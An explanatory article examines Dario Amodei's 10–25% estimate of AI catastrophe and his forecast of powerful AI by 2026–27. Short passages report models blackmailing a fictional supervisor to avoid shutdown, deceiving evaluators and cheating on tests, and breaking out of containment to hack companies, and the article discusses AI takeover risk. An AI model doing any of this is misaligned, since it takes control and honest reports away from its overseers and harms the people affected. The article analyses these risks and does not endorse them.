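# Anthropic's 10–25% catastrophe estimate and its forecast of powerful AI by 2027

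## The two claims and the terms they use

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In 2023 he put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10–25%, and in 2025 he put it at 25%. In October 2024 he wrote that "powerful AI", his term for AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away.

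The two claims seem at odds. Amodei says powerful AI would have a good chance of taking over the world if it tried to. If such a system may be a year or two away, and nobody can yet guarantee what it will try to do, it is unclear why he doesn't put the chance of catastrophe higher. Many people who expect powerful AI about as soon as he does think catastrophe is much more likely. He may be inconsistent, or he may have reasons that they reject. Part of the gap may also come from people estimating the probabilities of different events.

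### Amodei and his company

Amodei and six colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 as a rival to OpenAI. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they were concerned OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic released Claude in early 2023 and went public in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Its prospectus had dozens of pages on risks, including the possibility that people lose control of AI.

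Amodei makes his fortune from the technology whose risk he is estimating, and WLRN notes that sceptics have criticized him for advancing AI rapidly while issuing dire warnings about it. His estimate could be biased in either direction, since a low figure defends the business and a high one advertises the power of its product. But he did not invent the figure for the press. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Washington Post reporting on an internal 2022 memo, known from court records, in which Amodei already wrote of a "20 to 30 percent chance" of disaster.

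### What "powerful AI" means

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 on the good that AI could do, defined powerful AI by six properties. He avoids the commoner term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and loaded with science-fiction baggage. He expects a system that resembles today's large language models, the kind of program behind Claude and ChatGPT, though it might have a different design or consist of several models working together. The properties are these:

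1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove theorems that nobody has proved and write a difficult piece of software from nothing.
2. It has every tool that a person working remotely has: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. With these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
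3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, coming back with questions where a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones for its own use.
5. The computers that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei noted that models already worked at about that speed in 2024, and that the number of copies matched the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027.
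6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces on one, as people do in an organisation, perhaps with some of them specially trained for particular jobs.

His summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number of copies matters as much as the intelligence of each, because a single genius with an internet connection is no threat to a state, but millions working together at ten times human speed or more might be. The six properties describe only a system's abilities, not its aims, so a system could have all six and be entirely docile, hostile, or strange in some way nobody had thought of.

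In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeated the definition almost unchanged. He asked the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what should worry a national security adviser. His first worry is autonomy risk, the danger that AI systems themselves act against humanity. He judged that such a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to try. He separated this from the danger that people use obedient AI to destroy things or seize power, and from the economic upheaval that even a peaceful country of geniuses might cause. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) traced all these concerns to Amodei's strong belief that the country of geniuses will exist within a year or two. Since his alarm rests on this early date, the size of his figure is even more puzzling.

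### Alignment and misalignment

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so. Alignment is difficult because developers do not write a model's goals into it. They train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, first at predicting text and then at doing what people ask. The finished model may score well because it has adopted the goals its developers intended, or for some other reason that produces the same answers during training but different behaviour in situations the training did not include.

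Small-scale failures have already occurred. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of models that violated their instructions during testing and, in some cases, broke out of containment and hacked real companies. In controlled simulations, other models tried to deceive their evaluators or to blackmail a fictional supervisor who was about to shut them down. Testers built the blackmail scenario, so it is weak evidence of how a model behaves outside such setups. The break-ins are harder to dismiss because they reached companies outside the test.

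Alignment in this sense would not remove every danger. A system that faithfully did what its user wanted would still be catastrophic if its user wanted to release a plague. An estimate of the chance that "AI goes badly" therefore has to include misuse as well as misalignment, and two people who agree about AI can give different estimates because they disagree about terrorists or dictators.

### p(doom), and what a probability is conditional on

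People in the field often call their estimate p(doom), meaning the probability of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term began as a half-joke among specialists but had reached the general news by September 2026. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that questions about p(doom) were rising after a warning from Anthropic.

There is no agreed definition of doom, or of the period in which it would have to happen. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next ten years at more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Amodei's 2022 memo concerned the "destruction or permanent stunting of humanity", with no deadline. That covers much more than extinction, including futures in which people survive under a permanent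 tyranny or in some other condition from which they never recover. Two people who agreed completely about the risks could therefore give Hubinger's figure and the memo's. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, used a third definition. He told TVW that the median answer in a survey of AI researchers was something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it".

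The last five words of Scher's phrase make the survey answer a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another is true. An overall (or unconditional) probability is the chance without that assumption. A house below a dam might have a 1% chance of flooding in a given year, but a 40% chance in a year when the dam breaks. The overall chance is low because dams seldom break. If the owner learns that the dam has cracked, he should raise his overall estimate towards 40%, even though nothing about the house has changed.

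For AI, one relevant condition is the date. A person's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is an average over all the futures he thinks possible, including those in which powerful AI arrives in 2027, in 2045 or never, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. Amodei can therefore say 25% overall and consistently believe that the chance is higher if powerful AI arrives by 2027. The two numbers must be nearly the same if he is nearly certain of the early date, but they can differ more if he thinks it only a decent possibility, because the later and presumably safer futures lower his average. He hedges on the date, saying that powerful AI "could" be one or two years away and could also be considerably further out.

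A probability can also depend on what people decide to do, and Amodei now prefers to give his that way. CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him for his percentage in September 2026. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he answered that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because they were an easy way to express himself. He said a flat 10% sounds like a roll of the dice. He thought it more illuminating to say that the chance is very low on the right paths and could be higher than that on the wrong ones.

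### Why an early date seems to raise the risk

The usual view is that powerful AI is more likely to go wrong the sooner it arrives, mostly because preparations would be unfinished.

A short schedule leaves less time for alignment research. A company can buy more computing power within months and get a more capable model. Finding out why a model behaves as it does, and how to change it, depends on experiments and ideas that may fail, and spending more speeds this up less reliably. Some experiments also need a model capable enough to show the problem being studied. The most important period for this work is between the first model that shows the problem and the first that is dangerous because of it, and fast progress shortens that period. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’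 is coming* that there is a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. He added that much could still prevent it, but that people are putting far too little effort into working out how to live alongside AI more intelligent than themselves. Amodei agrees at least that time is short. In his September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace, he urged the industry to "make wise use of the time we gain".

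Law and institutions move more slowly still. A legislature may need years to pass a statute, and a regulator needs more years to hire people who understand what they are regulating. As of November 2026 the American arrangement was largely voluntary. TVW reports that President Trump had signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI. Rather than imposing an industry-wide mandate, he had chosen a partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies examine their leading models before release. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, it would be governed by rules much like these, whereas by 2040 thirteen more years of argument and accidents would have shaped them. Schools, employers and welfare systems would also have had longer to adapt by 2040. In a footnote to his optimistic essay, Amodei judged that even the pace of change he described there, in a scenario where things go well, was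 probably close to the limit of what society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

Competition makes both problems worse. A company that stops for six months to test a model loses little if its rivals are five years from the goal, but perhaps everything if they are six months from it. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026), Amodei holds that unchecked competition could lead companies to develop powerful systems faster than safety measures can keep pace. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years working there and at OpenAI, wrote that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He meant recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Hinton believes that this stage is close. If he is right, the last part of the race could be the quickest, and a developer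 that noticed a fault late would have little time to correct it.

### Why the date might matter less

These reasons show whether an early date raises or lowers the risk, but not by how much. Some people, including both the most and the least worried, think it changes the risk only a little.

TVW quotes Scher as saying that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far smarter than all humans, would go "catastrophically wrong" if humanity built it with current methods and current understanding. Someone who holds this view could think catastrophe very likely if superintelligent AI were built in 2027, and almost as likely if it were built in 2045 by developers still training models in the same way. The date still matters somewhat because understanding could improve over those eighteen years, but the argument implies that extra time would help only if somebody used it to find a better method.

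Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, and he thinks that "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger. Someone who agrees with him will give takeover a small probability regardless of the year.

Another reason for doubt is that waiting has its own risks. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that Amodei called for more time to put safety measures in place, but also warned that if development goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", which would make the chance of disaster very high. Hinton, however, told Channel 4 News that he doubts whether the prospect of China getting there first is a good reason to press on.

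The kind of system that arrives also matters. Powerful AI that comes soon will probably resemble today's language models, as Amodei expects, and researchers have studied those for years. Powerful AI that comes in twenty years may work on other principles, and some of what researchers have learned would no longer apply. An early system could therefore be more familiar, even though its makers would have less time to prepare for it.

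The arrival of powerful AI also need not coincide with the moment of greatest danger. Amodei rejects the idea that a country of geniuses would transform the world within days. However intelligent the AI is, cells take time to grow, factories take time to build, and people and laws change slowly. He expects AI to help build stronger AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than many imagine because factors other than intelligence will soon limit progress. If he is right, society would have some time to respond after powerful AI arrives as well as before. The argument is stronger for medicine, where trials take years no matter who designed the drug, than for attacks on computer networks, which face few such delays.

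## What the ten-to-twenty-five percent figure covers

The catastrophe figure comes from three spoken answers that Amodei gave to interviewers between July 2023 and September 2025. He worded each answer differently, and the wording affects how pessimistic the estimate is. A 25% chance of any disaster on the scale of a world war, extinction included, would be a much less pessimistic estimate than a 25% chance of human extinction alone.

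### The three statements

Amodei gave the earliest number on 10 July 2023, at a Fortune conference in Deer Valley, Utah. According to Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn asked him about existential risks, and he sorted his worries by date. He said bias and misinformation were already problems. In "a couple years" models would be good enough at science and biology to let people do harm they could not have done before. Later, models that act in the world might become too autonomous for anyone to stop, and he described existential risk as "the extreme end" of that worry.

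Amodei gave the number in reply to a different question, when Kahn asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI. He guessed that things would go really well, but with a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He can't have been counting bias and misinformation, which had already happened. He may have meant extinction alone, given how the conversation began, but someone asked for his general outlook on AI would more naturally answer about all the serious dangers together. He set no deadline. He added that it was "incumbent on us" to prevent the bad outcome, so he thought people could still change the odds, but it is unclear whether his 10% or 20% already allowed for those efforts.

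The best-known version of the estimate comes from an interview with Amodei that the investor Logan Bartlett released on 6 October 2023. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) quotes Amodei as putting the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. This is his most exact description of what the figure covers. It excludes a disaster confined to one industry or country but includes many outcomes short of extinction, such as an engineered plague that killed a billion people or a permanent dictatorship.

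The episode's chapter order fits this broader reading. In the chapter list for The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), "Probability of AI Catastrophe" comes immediately before "Misuse of AI". A 35-second chapter called "Will AI destroy humanity?" comes nearly forty minutes earlier. The producers chose those titles, so they are only weak evidence of what Amodei meant.

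Amodei also gave the other side of the estimate, which NewsBusters quotes as a "75 to 90% chance that this technology is developed and everything goes fine". The two ranges add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future in which nobody develops the technology. If he meant this literally, he assumed that powerful AI would arrive, so the 10–25% figure is not reduced by any chance that it never does. The chance that it arrives late could still lower the figure.

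On 17 September 2025 Amodei appeared at an Axios summit in Washington with Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," he replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, before giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These too add up to 100%, which leaves no separate probability for a mixed outcome, such as AI curing most cancers but leaving a fifth of workers unemployed. Amodei may have counted such outcomes as good or bad, thought them too unlikely to mention, or been speaking in round numbers.

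The rest of that conversation went well beyond extinction. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reports that it covered national security, models that cheat on tests, and the loss of white-collar jobs within one to five years, with unemployment possibly reaching double digits. Amodei did not say that unemployment alone would count as things going "really, really badly". But he gave the number while discussing these dangers, and he has also treated accidents and misuse as parts of the same problem elsewhere, telling CBS News that "just like it's gonna go wrong on its own", AI is also going to be misused by people.

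His estimates stayed within the same range and show no clear trend over three years in which AI advanced enormously, so the move from "10% or 20%" to 25% does not indicate growing alarm. The 25% figure is the top of the range he gave in October 2023, and Axios treated it as one he had given before. His internal memo of 2022 had a range of 20 to 30 percent.

### Outcome, period and conditions

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gave a more careful estimate in 2023. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes two of his probabilities. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, by which he meant AI able to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow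 irreversibly messed up" its future within the same ten years. Christiano stated an outcome, a period and a condition for each number, and his estimate more than doubles when the outcome is broader.

Other people's estimates show a similar gap. *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, mentions a forecasting study in which experts put existential risk from AI at 3% and an AI catastrophe at 12%. If Amodei's 25% were divided in the same proportion, about 6 percentage points would be existential risk. With Christiano's proportions, about 11 points would be futures in which most people die. Amodei gave no breakdown with any of his three statements, and his own could be quite different from either.

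This makes comparisons between Amodei and his colleagues unreliable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set his 25% beside the estimate of Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. If extinction accounts for less than 10 percentage points of Amodei's 25%, Hubinger is more worried about extinction, even though his figure is lower.

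The estimate also gives no time period, which makes a large difference. If the risk were spread evenly over time, a 25% chance of catastrophe within ten years would mean about 2.8% a year, while the same chance over 75 years would mean about 0.4% a year. The risk surely isn't spread evenly, since most of it would presumably come once powerful AI exists, but someone who hears "25%" still can't tell what period Amodei meant. PauseAI notes that people often leave the period out of such estimates.

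Amodei said in 2026 that he used to give "unconditional" probabilities. By that description, his figure already included a guess about how companies and governments would behave, so it is neither the chance of catastrophe if nobody takes precautions nor the chance if everyone does.

*If Anyone Builds It* objects to single numbers because they don't show whether someone thinks catastrophe can be prevented. One person may have a high p(doom) because he thinks the world can't prevent catastrophe, and another because he thinks it can but won't. If the public assumes that everyone with a high number thinks catastrophe can't be prevented, people may give up on precautions that would have worked. The objection applies equally to a moderate number like Amodei's. Someone could arrive at 25% by thinking the danger is 25% whatever anyone does, or by thinking it is 5% in a careful world and 45% in a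 careless one, and that the two worlds are equally likely. Only the second view gives someone a strong reason to argue for regulation.

### No published calculation

Amodei does not explain in his essays how he arrived at the figure. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) described as a 20,000-word warning about AI's imminent risks, sorts the dangers into five groups, from autonomy risk to the indirect effects of very rapid change. It gives no probability for any group or for all five combined.

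Amodei comes closest to an estimate when he writes that if people act "decisively and carefully" the risks can be overcome, and that he would "even say our odds are good". This statement is conditional and vague, since good odds could mean a 5% chance of disaster or a 35% chance. He also warns that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability" but gives no figure. In another 2026 essay, on policy, he wrote that autonomous misbehaviour could "in extreme cases" threaten humanity itself, again without a figure.

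A reader can't reconstruct the figure from his five groups of dangers alone. Suppose the five dangers were independent and each had a 5.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them did so would be 1 − 0.944⁵, or about 25%. A 25% chance of an AI takeover, with the other four dangers negligible, gives the same total. A critic who thinks takeover is very likely would disagree much more with the first view than with the second.

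The figure is best understood as a considered impression. Scribner points out that nobody has a scientific way to determine such odds, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, as saying that people who offer these numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Amodei argues at length in his essays that catastrophe is avoidable. Critics can test those arguments, but they can't check the number against them because he has not published the steps that would lead from the arguments to 25% rather than 10% or 50%.

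### How it became a chance of extinction

The day after the Bartlett interview, Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, relabelled the figure in a post: "Dario Amodei's P(doom) is 10–25%". The post, dated 7 October 2023, is listed in references that Sizzltek copied from Wikipedia. The investors who had recorded the interview did much the same when they released it again on a sister podcast, as Unsupervised Learning's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the Future of AGI*, and put "AI Doom Chances" in its title.

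Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted Amodei's sentence accurately on 17 October, but used it to introduce a podcast about doomsday scenarios and science fiction. A week later, NewsBusters went further with a headline giving AI a "One-in-Four Chance of Destroying Humans". The headline presented the top of his range as his estimate and replaced a civilizational catastrophe with extinction, though the article itself quoted what he had said.

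The same substitution happened in more careful outlets. In a 2025 column, Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, put Amodei's at 10–25%, and then said that the makers of AI see a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance that it "wipes away our species". Amodei did not use that definition when he gave the range. When VandeHei asked him for his p(doom) that September, Axios again explained the term as the chance that AI destroys humanity, although Amodei had rejected the term and answered in his own words.

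Other outlets made the outcome sound more or less severe than Amodei had. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described a "society-ending disaster", then a few lines later a range of scenarios that included "badly misused AI". Windows Central's headline gave a 25% chance that AI "could threaten job losses and security risks", a mild outcome that had arguably already happened, but the article ended by calling the same 25% the chance of "AI dooming us all". Scribner's 2026 summary, a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", is closer to what Amodei said than any of these.

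PauseAI's list ranks Amodei's figure just above the risk of dying from one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which is about 17%. That comparison would be fair if his figure were the chance that everybody dies. If it also covers futures in which most people live under a tyranny or rebuild after a terrible war, the comparison exaggerates the danger he described.

Amodei, as well as the press, contributed to the confusion. He answered a question about p(doom) with a number, when he could have declined or said what he was counting. He also writes in milder terms than many of his critics would like. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei writes "autonomy" where he should write "AI takeover" or "everyone dies", which makes the warning easy to ignore for people who would rather not listen.

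### The dispute over his motives

The more common charge against Amodei is that he talks up the danger to sell his product. Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human*, argued that AI leaders gain by frightening investors with claims that the technology could devastate humanity, then presenting themselves as the remedy. Hubinger's extinction estimate drew the same suspicion in September 2026 because he published it weeks before a stock-market flotation that, Axios reported, could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios did not find this persuasive, because prominent people in AI had been giving similar warnings for years.

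Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips AI companies use, makes a different version of the charge. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that the company accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", meaning that he wanted rules that would hurt competitors who give their models away. An established company can gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic had already told Fortune that the transparency standard Amodei advocates would cover Anthropic too. Nvidia has its own interest in the dispute, because Anthropic supports export controls on the chips Nvidia sells.

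Using fear as marketing is also risky. Hubinger's estimate reached the public in the same week as Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which drew over 110 million views. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". A company that wanted only to impress investors would be unlikely to choose a message that leads legislators to consider banning its main product.

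The opposite suspicion is that 25% is the highest figure someone in Amodei's position can give. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that he is essentially optimistic about overcoming the danger, "but he would say that", since he is one of the people who will benefit. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks a conflict of interest for anyone who leads or co-founded a company building the most advanced AI. It describes this as an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. That seems right, because someone who came to believe that catastrophe was 80% likely would find it hard to keep running such a company. Its chief executive will therefore tend to be a person with a lower estimate, however honest he is.

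A 25% estimate is a poor way to justify building powerful AI. Axios observed that almost nobody would accept even a 10% risk from an aeroplane or a drug, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough reason to shut down the whole field. If Amodei had wanted to reassure people, he could have said, as Yann LeCun has, that the danger is less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

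Amodei answered both camps in July 2025, on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said, as Lichtenberg reports. He called it an "outrageous lie" that he wants to control the industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely. His anger stemmed from his father's death in 2006, from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. Amodei said this had taught him how urgent such problems are. He also called some doomers' argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense".

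The story about his father makes greed a less convincing explanation of why he builds AI, but it doesn't show that his estimate is right. It also suggests another way the estimate could be too low, because someone who believes that a few years' delay would mean more deaths has a reason to hope the danger is manageable, even without a financial motive. In 2025 he resented the accusation that he "wants to slow things down", and fourteen months later he was calling for a slower pace himself.

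The 2022 internal memo is strong evidence that he did not invent the danger as advertising, but it slightly supports the suspicion that he later softened his estimate. The memo's estimate of 20% to 30% was for humanity's "destruction or permanent stunting". At the Fortune conference the following year, he gave 10% or 20% for the possibility that "this will go wrong", which seems broader and so should have a higher probability. He may have become more hopeful in between, or he may have chosen a lower number for a business audience. The two ranges meet at 20%, and by 2025 he was saying 25% in public, so any softening was small and did not last.

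## The forecast of powerful AI by 2026 or 2027

Amodei has explained his forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive much more fully than his 25% estimate of catastrophe. He has published several forecasts, given probabilities for some, and set out his reasoning. Most are more tentative than their reputation suggests, and the most definite one comes from a page on Anthropic's website.

### The dated forecasts

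In 2007, Amodei told a friend that AI would exceed the human brain by 2040, according to New York Times reporting relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. In October 2024, he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer.

Anthropic's official forecast dates from March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on a national plan for AI. On the web page announcing its recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay, which was less definite. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Someone who thought the chance was 20% could honestly write the second sentence but not the first.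 The submission also states more firmly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In another statement, Amodei said it would arrive possibly in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030.

Anthropic also set a slightly lower threshold in both documents. It required intellectual ability "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel laureates, whereas Amodei had required ability greater than theirs, and it omitted the millions of fast copies from its list of properties.

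In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei assumed "a decent chance" that powerful AI would come within one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few. Fortune reported the first forecast as a certainty, writing that he had said AI as capable as all humans *will* arrive within two years. Fortune also judged that he had predicted AI's capabilities better than its effects on the world.

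The following month, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%. He assigned about half of the remaining 10% to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and the other half to the possibility that AI never quite masters tasks whose results are hard to check. He had only a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. That means even odds by February 2028 or February 2029, so his estimate for the end of 2027 must have been below one half, perhaps well below.

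Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer", which points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. His earliest date had therefore slipped by roughly a year in the twenty months since his first essay. A forecast that keeps moving later deserves some suspicion, but he had told Patel he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two, and a one-year slip is small compared with his disagreement with people who expect powerful AI in the 2040s.

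### Why he expects it so soon

Amodei argues that models improve predictably with more computing power, that this improvement extends to nearly every mental task, and that AI then speeds up its own development.

Scaling laws describe the predictable part of AI progress. When developers train a larger model on more data with more computing power, its errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve. Developers can extend that curve to estimate the errors of models they haven't built yet. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document this. He told Patel that he had held the idea since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever methods matter very little compared with a few basic factors, mainly the amount of computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at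 any scale.

Developers now add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Amodei says results in this stage also improve in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing resources. If raising a test score from 40% to 50% takes ten times as much training, raising it from 50% to 60% takes ten times as much again. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic projected that training a single leading model would require about five gigawatts of power by 2027, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

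This step would fail if chips, electricity or money ran short, and Amodei's own caution shows how money might. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. He told Patel that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing power for 2027 on the assumption of two more such years, it would go bankrupt even with $800 billion in revenue. Patel asked why someone expecting a country of geniuses would hold back. Amodei answered that the technology could arrive on time but the revenue could take years to follow. That caution is sensible for a company, but if every developer reasons this way, computing power may grow more slowly than the forecast requires.

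The curves also measure errors and test scores, and they don't show when a model becomes a Nobel-level scientist. Amodei relies on the record so far to estimate that point. Models have gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. He says this matches what he expected to within a year or two. In his January essay he recalled that three years earlier AI had struggled with elementary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. He argued that if the trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

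Amodei expects reinforcement learning to bring broad improvement once developers use enough different tasks, because he has seen more varied training do this before. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-1 on a narrow range of text, mostly fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds. Its successor, GPT-2, was trained on a wide range of internet text and picked up abilities nobody had set out to teach it. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern.

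The forecast could fail for work that is hard to check. A computer can test whether a program runs, but not whether a novel is good or a plan for a Mars mission is sound. Amodei calls this his one fundamental uncertainty, even over long periods. He says models already apply much of what they learn from checkable tasks to other tasks. If they never apply enough of it, AI might become superb at programming but only fair at science, which would fall short of powerful AI.

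Patel also pointed out that models don't learn on the job. His human video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he can't help it improve as he could an employee. Amodei replied that a model can take in about a million words at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that programmers seldom complain that Claude is new to the company. Patel thought programming was a special case, because the existing code already records most of what a newcomer must know. He seems right, since few other jobs leave such a complete record. Amodei thinks present methods "may just be enough" without learning on the job, but said he didn't know for sure. He thought developers had a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two.

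The last step is recursive self-improvement, which has begun in a small way because AI writes much of Anthropic's code. In January 2026 Amodei thought that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation by itself. A month later he estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's progress by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and he expected the speedup to grow to 25% and then 40%.

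These numbers are modest for such a near-term forecast. A 40% speed-up fits about seventeen months of ordinary progress into a year. Unless the speed-up becomes much larger, powerful AI by early 2027 would require ordinary progress to be close to producing it already.

The loop may also be weaker than it appears from inside a company. Amodei himself mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If writing code were 40% of the work of building a model and AI did it instantly, the whole job would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gain inside Anthropic is "really unambiguous", because the company is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and sees the results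 every few months in new models. Those models are evidence that the company is progressing quickly, but they don't show how much AI contributes to that progress.

His record on code shows how hard the loop is to measure. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By February 2026 he said this had happened at Anthropic and at many of its customers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of his latest essay, puts Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's systems at more than 80%, which is consistent with his claim but doesn't confirm it. He told Patel that the share of lines written by AI was "a very weak criterion", because engineers do much besides write code.

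### Greenblatt's test of the official prediction

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to make Anthropic's prediction testable. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he argued that powerful AI as Amodei describes it could do three things with virtually no human help: carry out AI research and development, do the remote part of scientific research at a given company in most fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. He thought AI research would be the easiest to judge, at least for people at AI companies.

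Anthropic had not said how likely it considered the prediction, so Greenblatt assumed its estimate was about 50%. His own was around 6%, though he thought powerful AI was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

He also regretted that Anthropic had published almost no earlier milestones that people could check, so he made some on its behalf. He took *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and compressed its schedule to about 60% of its length so that powerful AI would finish training at the start of March 2027. This gave the following path.

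| Date | How much faster AI makes research engineers | What AI can usually do alone |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Engineering tasks of about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Engineering tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Engineering tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Engineering tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | No figure needed | Virtually all research engineering |
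| February 2027 | No figure needed | Virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | No figure needed | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower, so he thought AI in December 2026 would roughly match the March 2026 row. He relied mainly on measurements by METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Extending the trend, he projected that this length would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. He thought this overstated the models' ability, because tasks inside a company are messier than test problems, and guessed that the equivalent length for those tasks was about half.

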